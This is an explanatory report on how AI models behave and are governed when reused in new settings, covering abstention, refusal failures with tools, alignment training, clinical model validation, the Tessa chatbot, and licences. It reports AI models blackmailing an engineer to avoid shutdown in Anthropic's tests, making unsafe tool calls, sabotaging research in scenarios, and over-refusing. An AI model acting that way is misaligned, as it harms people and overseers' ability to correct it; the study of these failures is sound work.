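A general-purpose model can be asked questions much further from its training than another hospital's messages. Ideally it would then say that it does not know. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a careful person would decline to answer, for example because the answer is unknown, the question leaves out something essential or its premise is false. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step, made models worse at declining by 24% on average.

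This happened even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models get most of their special training, so using a model outside the subjects it was trained on does not fully explain the problem. A likely reason is that this training rewards correct answers and gives no credit for admitting ignorance, which teaches the model to guess.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) includes a case more clearly outside a model's field, with detailed questions about Carnatic music, the classical tradition of southern India, which rarely comes up in training text. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered confidently and almost never abstained. A model that the researchers had trained to abstain balanced answering and declining better, so developers can at least partly correct this tendency.

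Excessive caution is also a failure, and a test that counted only wrong answers would miss it, giving a perfect score to a model that declined every question. According to *CoRefine* (2026), safety fine-tuning often makes models refuse when further reasoning could have resolved their uncertainty. The researchers apply a method trained on mathematics to 205 multiple-choice biology questions, with "insufficient information" as an extra option. The test differs from the training in both its subject and the behaviour it requires, since the mathematics training always required an answer.

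All this is indirect evidence about narrowly specialised models. DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model, and none of these studies fine-tunes a model on one subject, such as contracts, and then tests it on another, such as medicine. The hospital's sorter is also more limited than any of the models studied. It has only two outputs, so it will mark even an advertisement or a message in an unfamiliar language as urgent or not urgent. The second hospital could add a third output that sends doubtful messages straight to a nurse, but it would have to check that the sorter sent the right messages there.

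### From chat to tools

Developers have done much of their safety training and testing in chat, where the worst a model can do is write something harmful. Many companies now connect models to tools that send payments, change records or run programs, so the same weights can also cause harm by acting.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals carry over from chat to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave five open models tools for tasks such as retrieving patient records and changing students' grades. Each request came in a chat version and two versions with tools, one worded to put pressure on the model. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it requested protected data or skipped a required approval. The table shows the results without the added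 pressure.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe tool call | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. A buyer who compared only their chat results would have rated them about the same. Command R's low rate of unsafe calls is partly due to how rarely it used tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

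Some of the difference may come from wording, because the researchers reworded each request for the tool version, often naming the tool to use. The five models in the table are also small or fairly old by current standards. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the wording problem by using identical prompts, and also reports that models that refused in text committed violations once they had tools.

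Gupta and colleagues found that adding safety reminders to the standing instructions helped some models more than others. The rate of unsafe calls among previously refused requests fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but hardly changed for Mistral.

The researchers also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model then called no tool. The pattern could help with monitoring, but it does not fully explain the gap.

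Newer and larger models have the problem too, though to a lesser degree. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests paired with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. The tools only helped the models examine the picture, for example by zooming in or reading text. Every model more often failed to refuse when it could use the tools. The average failure rate rose from 32.3% to 38.0%. For Claude Opus 4.7 it rose from 20.8% to 25.5%, and for GPT-5.4 from 14.6% to 16.8%.

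These tools gave the models no new way to do harm, so the change in setting was small. Takehi and colleagues suspect that the harmful request gets buried under the tools' output. Failures increased with the number of tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that is about to refuse has little reason to call a tool. In a better test, repeating the original request and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average. The content of the tool's output seemed not to matter, since failures were about as common with a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture.

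In Move B, the hospital first lets its model send replies. It could later let the model book appointments or open patients' records without changing any of its weights, but earlier results from chat would no longer cover everything the model can do.

### Alignment training that carries over and training that does not

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. In 2025 it published tests that gave models access to tools and put them in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one test, a model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude 4 sometimes did so. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, blame this mainly on the model's safety training, which was almost entirely chat without tools. Such training had been enough when people mostly used the models to chat.

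Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over three tests. The most obvious of several remedies tried, training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

Another dataset worked at least as well with far less text. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on these reduced misbehaviour to about zero, although the model had no tools in them and faced no dilemma of its own. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test scores but did not improve the audit results to match. A developer who trains this way therefore loses the test as a useful warning sign while most of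 the problem remains.

Less direct training also carried over to new settings. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not written around blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

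In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is some evidence that safety results carry over to new settings. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and testing a model on another deception benchmark is a smaller change than giving it a new job.

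In December 2026, Lindsey, from the same company, gave a less optimistic account, saying that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Both findings can be true. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets, kept the best, and showed that some training can carry over a long way, whereas Lindsey describes what often happens. The May results also include plenty of poor carry-over, from chat to tools and from the test dilemmas to the audit. Success could also depend on details of the training data. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

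The two accounts also measure success differently. A model can stop blackmailing people in a few fictional companies and still behave badly in situations nobody has tested. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, and they ran most of their experiments on models smaller than Anthropic's largest.

In one of their tests, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model had partly tied its good behaviour to the character it was trained to play. This matters particularly for reuse, because companies that build products on a model often give the assistant a name of their own. If the hospital gives its assistant another name in Move B, it should run its safety tests under that name.

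## Deployed systems that were moved to a new setting

Hospital records are good evidence of how well an AI system works after it is moved to a new setting, because they show what later happened to each patient. Researchers have compared these outcomes with the predictions of several widely sold tools. Some tools did much worse than their makers had reported, but others still worked well, often after the new hospital had adjusted them.

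### A sepsis alarm at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and guessing would score 0.5.

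*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, so it flagged about 38 stays for each patient whose care it might have improved.

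The move to Michigan does not explain the whole gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The definition can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) later scored a newer version of the model on one set of patients against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94.

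A study of nine hospitals provides better evidence that the setting matters, because it avoids most differences in method. The Epic sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

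The model also had a flaw unrelated to the move. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the model looked accurate mainly on predictions it made after doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. It correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time over the whole stay but 62% of the time on earlier data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*. A hospital that tested the model on its own patients and counted every prediction could therefore have approved an alarm that mostly flagged patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

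### Local training and a second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also started recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had done this. Version 1 ran silently in the background, so they could compare the two versions on the same patients. Version 2 had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. The table shows version 2's results when each site sets the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

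| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The four sites still differed after local training. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, so its alerts were not the most reliable even though it had the highest AUC. False alarms were still common at every site. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

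The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score that early. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Since all four systems trained the model locally, the study does not show how much of the benefit came from local training and how much from Epic's other changes.

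Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, was more cautious. Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on about 250,000 of the group's past visits. Before the group decided whether to use the model, they ran it for over five months without showing doctors the scores, so it didn't affect any patient's treatment. At one possible alert setting, it caught 82% of sepsis cases, and about one in nine flagged visits was a real case. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactic acid test, which is often a sign that the doctor already suspects sepsis. The second hospital in Move A could test its copy of the message sorter in the same way.

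Other hospitals have been slower to change. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

Even so, an early version of the alarm seems to have helped patients at MetroHealth, in Cleveland. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in 2019, three years before Epic released version 2. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, identifies the alarm as Epic's. For about half the patients, the alarm put a flag in the record and notified a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 for the others, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The hospital did not give more antibiotics overall.

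The trial took place at one hospital, and the pharmacists may deserve much of the credit. But it measured patient outcomes, whereas the Michigan study mainly measured how well the model predicted. A mediocre model can be useful if the right person gets the alert and has time to act on it, so the second hospital would need to test its whole message-sorting procedure as well as the sorter's accuracy.

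### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues collected 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering over 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's own AUCs with the averages from those studies for the models that more than one study examined.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Average in outside studies | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
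| Intensive care or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The model that predicts intensive care or death still performed well in new settings. Across data on more than half a million patients, its average score was almost the same as Epic's figure. Its lowest score came from a group of 500 patients with COVID-19, though it did about as well as usual in two other COVID-19 groups.

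The readmission model lost only a little accuracy at a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, where its AUC was 0.69. At Duke University, it did no better than guessing (AUC 0.51) among patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital. That group had only 467 people, so the figure is uncertain, but accuracy seems to have fallen less in a new country than with a new kind of patient in the same country. A rule that required a new test only when a model moved to another organisation could miss the larger drop.

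### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google's image model detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. The software was supposed to give an answer within ten minutes and had the required approval in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics to see how it worked in practice (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020).

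*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, in MIT Technology Review, reports that Google's software rejected more than a fifth of the eye photographs nurses took. Google had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones instead of guessing, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose pictures it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures, and some thought the rejected ones showed healthy eyes.

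Slow internet added to the delays. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had waited since 6 a.m. while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours. When the system worked, nurses liked it, and one screened 1,000 patients on her own.

During the study, the researchers changed the procedure to have specialists review the rejected photographs alongside patients' records, so that fewer people had to travel unnecessarily (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This solved part of the problem without retraining.

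Recognising the disease was not the main difficulty. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients at Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020, and finds the software 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. The software detected 91.4% of those cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. An accuracy test alone would therefore have supported the move, even though it gave little information about wasted journeys or the queue at the clinic.

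Photograph quality was a problem in the United States as well as Thailand. In a study that The Hospitalist describes, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures in primary care, while the specialist clinics used a trained photographer.

Google's algorithm has since done well in India, where clinics have used it for more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied a random sample of 4,537 of them. The software detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly found no severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate rather than healthy. Several of the researchers work for Google, but a random sample of ordinary use is better evidence than selected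 success stories. The team recommends that developers of all such software monitor it after release and publish the results.

### Breast screening with local thresholds

A more recent Google project included local adjustment in its plan. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes tests of Google's mammography software at five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each service because patients and procedures differed. On past scans from 115,973 women, the detection rate was 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 7.54. The software also found a quarter of the cancers that two human readers had missed and that were discovered between screenings.

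The researchers then ran the software at 12 London sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. Current scans differed from the historical data, and the researchers adjusted the thresholds as they monitored how many women the software would recall. If they had relied on the good results from old scans, they might have discovered the difference only after it had affected patients.

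In their companion study, also on past cases, panels of specialists made the final decision when the software disagreed with a human reader. The panels wrongly overruled the software on 93 cancers, a problem that no choice of threshold could fix. The AI-assisted procedure still did about as well overall as two human readers, with an estimated 46% fewer readings.

### Tessa's new answers

The chatbot Tessa was still used for its original purpose after Cass, the company that ran it, changed its software. Psychologists had built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, with funding from the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). The version they tested could only choose from prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass added a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

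In May 2023, NEDA was closing its helpline and promoting the chatbot Tessa. A consultant named Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It gave her tips on losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, though many people would find it ordinary. NEDA disabled Tessa less than a day after receiving screenshots from Maxwell.

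Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade, but NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have agreed to it. Cass and NEDA had also been warned earlier, in October 2022, when the head of another eating disorder charity complained that Tessa had recommended "healthy" snacks over crisps. Months later, Cass said that this answer came from the prewritten script, but a psychologist who had helped write the script denied it.

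This resembles Move B, because software limited to a fixed set of outputs began writing freely to vulnerable people. The psychologists' tests of the scripted version gave no evidence about the new answers. Binding Tessa to its original purpose would not have helped, since its purpose was still to prevent eating disorders. A duty to re-evaluate after a significant modification would have applied, provided Cass told someone about the upgrade.

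Testing the new answers in isolation might not have been enough either. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment, published in February 2026, in which general-purpose chatbots identified medical conditions with 95% accuracy in laboratory tests. When people described the same kind of problem in conversation, accuracy fell below 35%. The share of correct recommendations about what to do next fell less, from over 56% to about 44%. The experiment used invented medical scenarios and no fine-tuning for a particular hospital, but it suggests that in Move B, clinicians who grade the model's replies only to complete, clearly written messages may badly overestimate how well it will answer real patients.

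### How failures come to light

These cases prove that a system can pass its original tests and then perform worse than expected elsewhere, but they don't establish how often this happens. In Patel and colleagues' review, the outside results for version 1 of the sepsis model come from 11 sets of hospital data, though hundreds of hospitals used the model. Those 11 are not a random sample, because they come from institutions with researchers who had the time and the records to check.

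According to Wong, Currey and colleagues, health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Staff at these hospitals may learn to ignore a tool that fails, and they have little reason to write a paper about one that works well.

Published studies may also overrepresent successes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes four studies of sepsis alerts, and all four found that care became faster or more complete. These results are much more encouraging than those from the accuracy studies of Epic's version 1. The two kinds of study measure different things, but a hospital whose new alert made no difference may also be less likely to publish the result.

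Even a careful study can miss some of a model's failures. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a case and the patient was never treated, the study counted the patient as not having sepsis and did not record the model's error.

In the cases that became public, someone could see that something was wrong. Maxwell had her screenshots, the Thai nurses had a queue of patients, and the Michigan researchers had a list of people with sepsis. But an applicant who pays more for insurance because of an accurate score (Move C) might see only the price, and the insurer's records would show the model working as intended.

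## Whether stated purposes are recorded, passed on and enforced

A rule that bound the hospital's sorter to patient care would work only if somebody wrote that purpose down, passed it on with every copy and noticed when a user ignored it. Researchers have counted how often developers, mostly those on Hugging Face, record and pass on such information. There is much less evidence about whether anyone notices misuse.

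### What model cards record

Most developers who document a public model use a model card, a format that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Its section on intended use has fields for the main uses, main users and out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope field covers related tasks that people might wrongly try, and one suggested entry warns against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens. The hospital could write that its sorter puts patients' messages in order for nurses to read, and that nobody should use it to answer patients or price insurance. But developers can define the intended use as broadly as they like, and a card by itself does not oblige its readers to follow it.

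*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them (43%). Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. However, only 17.4% of the cards had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation, compared with 74.3% for training. Among the top 100 cards, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. Of the completed sections on uses, 8.1% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses. The researchers found sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed some warnings.

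Lack of time hardly justifies these gaps. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Downloads of those models then rose moderately.

Model cards have become more common since then. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. But they say the safety sections often give general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without explaining what the developers tested or how the model failed.

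Model cards have become more common, but their content seems to have improved less. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to convert the documentation of 97,940 models into standard machine-readable records. Of these records, 16.7% included technical limitations, 9.8% included safety risks and none included intended uses.

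The zero probably reflects the program's limits more than developers' omissions, because people who read the cards do find such statements. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that roughly 60% of 100 cards list out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 popular cards cover intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Someone considering a single model therefore has a fair chance of finding out what it is for, but an inspector would struggle to check thousands of models automatically.

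A few developers go further and attach a condition to reuse. According to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, the card for the language model Falcon-180B places production use out of scope unless the user has adequately assessed the risks. This amounts to a voluntary rule that users re-evaluate a model before reusing it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. Chae and colleagues point out that this duty generally does not apply to free and open-source models, the ones people can copy most freely, unless they pose a systemic risk.

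### What survives copying and fine-tuning

Laufer and colleagues arranged the models on Hugging Face into family trees that connect each fine-tuned model to its parent. Model cards became shorter and contained more template text further down the trees. Licences also tended to become more permissive, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Someone who downloads a model several generations removed from the original may therefore not find the original's warnings or restrictions.

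In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to models and then to applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They searched for code that loads a model and found 362,424 links between models and applications with known licences. In 35.5% of these links, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. In most of those cases, the model had an AI-specific licence that restricted its use, while the application had a permissive licence without those restrictions. The table shows how often an application kept the same kind of licence as its model.

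| Licence on the model | Main condition | Applications that kept this kind of licence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Credit the author | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Share derived work on the same terms | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | Do not use commercially | 6.7% |
| AI-specific | Often, avoid listed uses and pass the terms on | 0.4% |

These figures count missing terms and do not show that anybody used a model for a forbidden purpose. Some of the conflicts may not be legal breaches, since an application that fetches a model from Hugging Face when it runs may not be redistributing the model. Still, people who obtain such an application usually could not learn of the restrictions from its licence. Ordinary compliance software would not warn them, because the EU's standard table of compatible licences has no rules for AI-specific ones. Checking against that table would have flagged only 3.2% of the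 links.

Developers also drop terms that are easy to keep. Permissive licences require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and the copyright notice. A later study of such licences, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 95.8% of the models lacked the full text. Among applications that used models with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Developers would probably be no more reliable in passing on a statement of purpose if it depended on the same habits.

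Chae and colleagues suggest that developers sign model cards cryptographically and that hosting sites automatically copy information about a model's origins to its fine-tuned versions. These measures could keep a purpose attached to a model as long as people share the model through those sites, but nobody has measured whether they would reduce misuse.

### Licences that restrict use

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people use a model but forbid a list of uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online form that generates these licences from ten compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) reports that nearly all the clauses in existing licences simply prohibit a use, and that almost every licence covers discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

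A list of prohibited uses restricts a model less than a stated purpose does. A licence that bound the sorter to patient care would rule out insurance pricing without mentioning it. A RAIL licence would stop Move C only if its drafter had thought to list insurance pricing, or if a court decided that the insurer's scores broke another clause, such as the one on discrimination.

In January 2024, 24.0% of the 174,163 licensed models on Hugging Face had a RAIL licence. By May 2025, McDuff and colleagues put the share at 12.1% of almost 650,000. Although the share fell, the number of models with a RAIL licence nearly doubled, from about 42,000 to 79,000. Chae and colleagues found acceptable use policies for 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

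Some developers have also changed their approach or been inconsistent. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards and licences do not mention it. Most of the models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which Chae and colleagues think legally rules out extra limits on use.

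Model makers have rarely tried to enforce their restrictions. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that companies had suspended accounts but none had asked a court for damages or an order to stop. They consider this significant because good test cases existed. Many people had used open image models to make sexual images of real people without consent, which the licences almost universally prohibit. Since then, Meta has sent a legal notice to a small open-source project called Heretic, according to *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*. This falls well short of a court judgment, and the full claims are not public, but the notice probably concerns Meta's Llama models.

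Henderson and Lemley doubt that a US court would enforce many of these restrictions. A licence normally works because a copyright owner can refuse permission, but they argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights. A contract might still bind the person who agreed to it, but not someone else who gets the model or its outputs from that person.

Contracts between identified companies are more promising. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a lawsuit by Fastcase, which supplies court decisions, against the legal technology company Alexi. Fastcase alleges that Alexi changed its business and breached its licence by using the data to train and run a competing product. Alexi denies a breach and reads the licence more broadly. The dispute concerns data, but the hospital could put a similar clause in a contract with the buyer of its sorter. The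 hospital would have more trouble detecting a breach, however, because an insurer's pricing software would be hidden from it, whereas Fastcase could see Alexi's public product.

The main practical weakness of licences is that compliance is hard to check. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for checking it as "severely lacking". Software can search public code for a model's name, but it is less able to tell what someone is using the model for.

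Hosting sites can help with enforcement in obvious cases. In 2022 and 2023 Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and its staff cited a licence when they explained the decision, as Gorwa and Veale recount in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). But the site can only see what people upload, not what they do with copies on their own computers.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses are harmful and ban them for everyone. Public authorities can then sue without relying on a licence, as San Francisco's city attorney did in 2024 against the owners of websites that misused open image models. California has combined legislation with licensing. Under its AI Transparency Act, AI companies' licences must require licensees to keep a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A company that learns that a licensee has removed this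 ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Lawmakers could protect a statement of purpose in the same way, but a company would still have no duty to revoke the licence until it learned of the breach.

### Access through the maker's servers

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has much more control over how the model is used than one that publishes them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list measures such as monitoring use, limiting the number of requests, updating safeguards and cutting off a customer. They conclude that developers should host the most capable models themselves and give access only to identified users. Their paper argues for this policy but does not measure how much misuse hosting prevents.

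Hosts do sometimes suspend accounts for misuse. Henderson and Lemley mention that OpenAI found foreign influence campaigns among its users in 2024. Such reports cover only what a company caught and chose to publish, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it missed.

Hosting the model would let the hospital refuse to serve the insurer, which is the clearest advantage of hosting over a licence. But as with the voice model, the hospital could not easily detect a permitted customer passing scores on to an insurer, and an outsider would find this even harder. The public register that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose would list the model and its risks, but not what each customer did with the results.

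Move A would also reduce patients' privacy, because the second hospital would have to send their messages to the first hospital's computers. With its own copy of the model, it could keep the messages in the building. Toh and Jain accept that private, local use is a real benefit of published weights, and would keep such weights available for less capable models. By their criteria, use in a high-stakes field can also justify tighter access, so it is unclear how they would treat a small medical model.

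### Software that keeps a model on its topic

Companies can also build the purpose into the product by giving a chatbot standing instructions to discuss only appointments, adding a filter that blocks other subjects, or restricting the system to a fixed set of outputs.

Fixed outputs are the most dependable of these, until someone adds generated answers, as happened with Tessa. Standing instructions are less reliable. Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested safety reminders, which helped some models much more than others. Those reminders weren't about subject matter, but a company that relies on instructions to keep a chatbot on topic should expect similar variation and test its own system.

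Outsiders can check a topic limit more easily than a licence or a host's monitoring. An inspector with access to the product can ask it questions about permitted and forbidden subjects and count the mistakes, including needless refusals, without seeing any customer's data.

A topic limit lasts only as long as the organisation running the system wants to keep it. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to prevent harmful changes to a model once its weights were public, though researchers were trying to make such changes harder. The limit therefore works best on a hosted system, where the customer cannot alter the software.

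Even a perfect topic limit may not enforce a purpose. The insurer in Move C would give the sorter text about people's health and receive the usual urgency scores. The subject and the outputs would be the same as at the hospital, so a filter would not block the insurer's use.

### Orders to delete models

Regulators have occasionally made companies destroy models. The best-known example is the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) case against Everalbum, which made a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC, which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, said that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them. The company had also used faces from users' photos to develop technology that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts,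 along with the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed using users' photos or videos.

Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep much of what it had gained from them. The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against the company formerly called Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data without their parents' permission. European data protection regulators can also order that some unlawfully trained models be erased.

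The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid focused more on how a company used a system. Rite Aid's face recognition had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the FTC accused the chain of failing to test the system's accuracy before using it in shops. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the chain to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

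That last requirement covers only copies whose holders Rite Aid could identify. The same order would be much harder to carry out for a model that thousands of strangers had downloaded.

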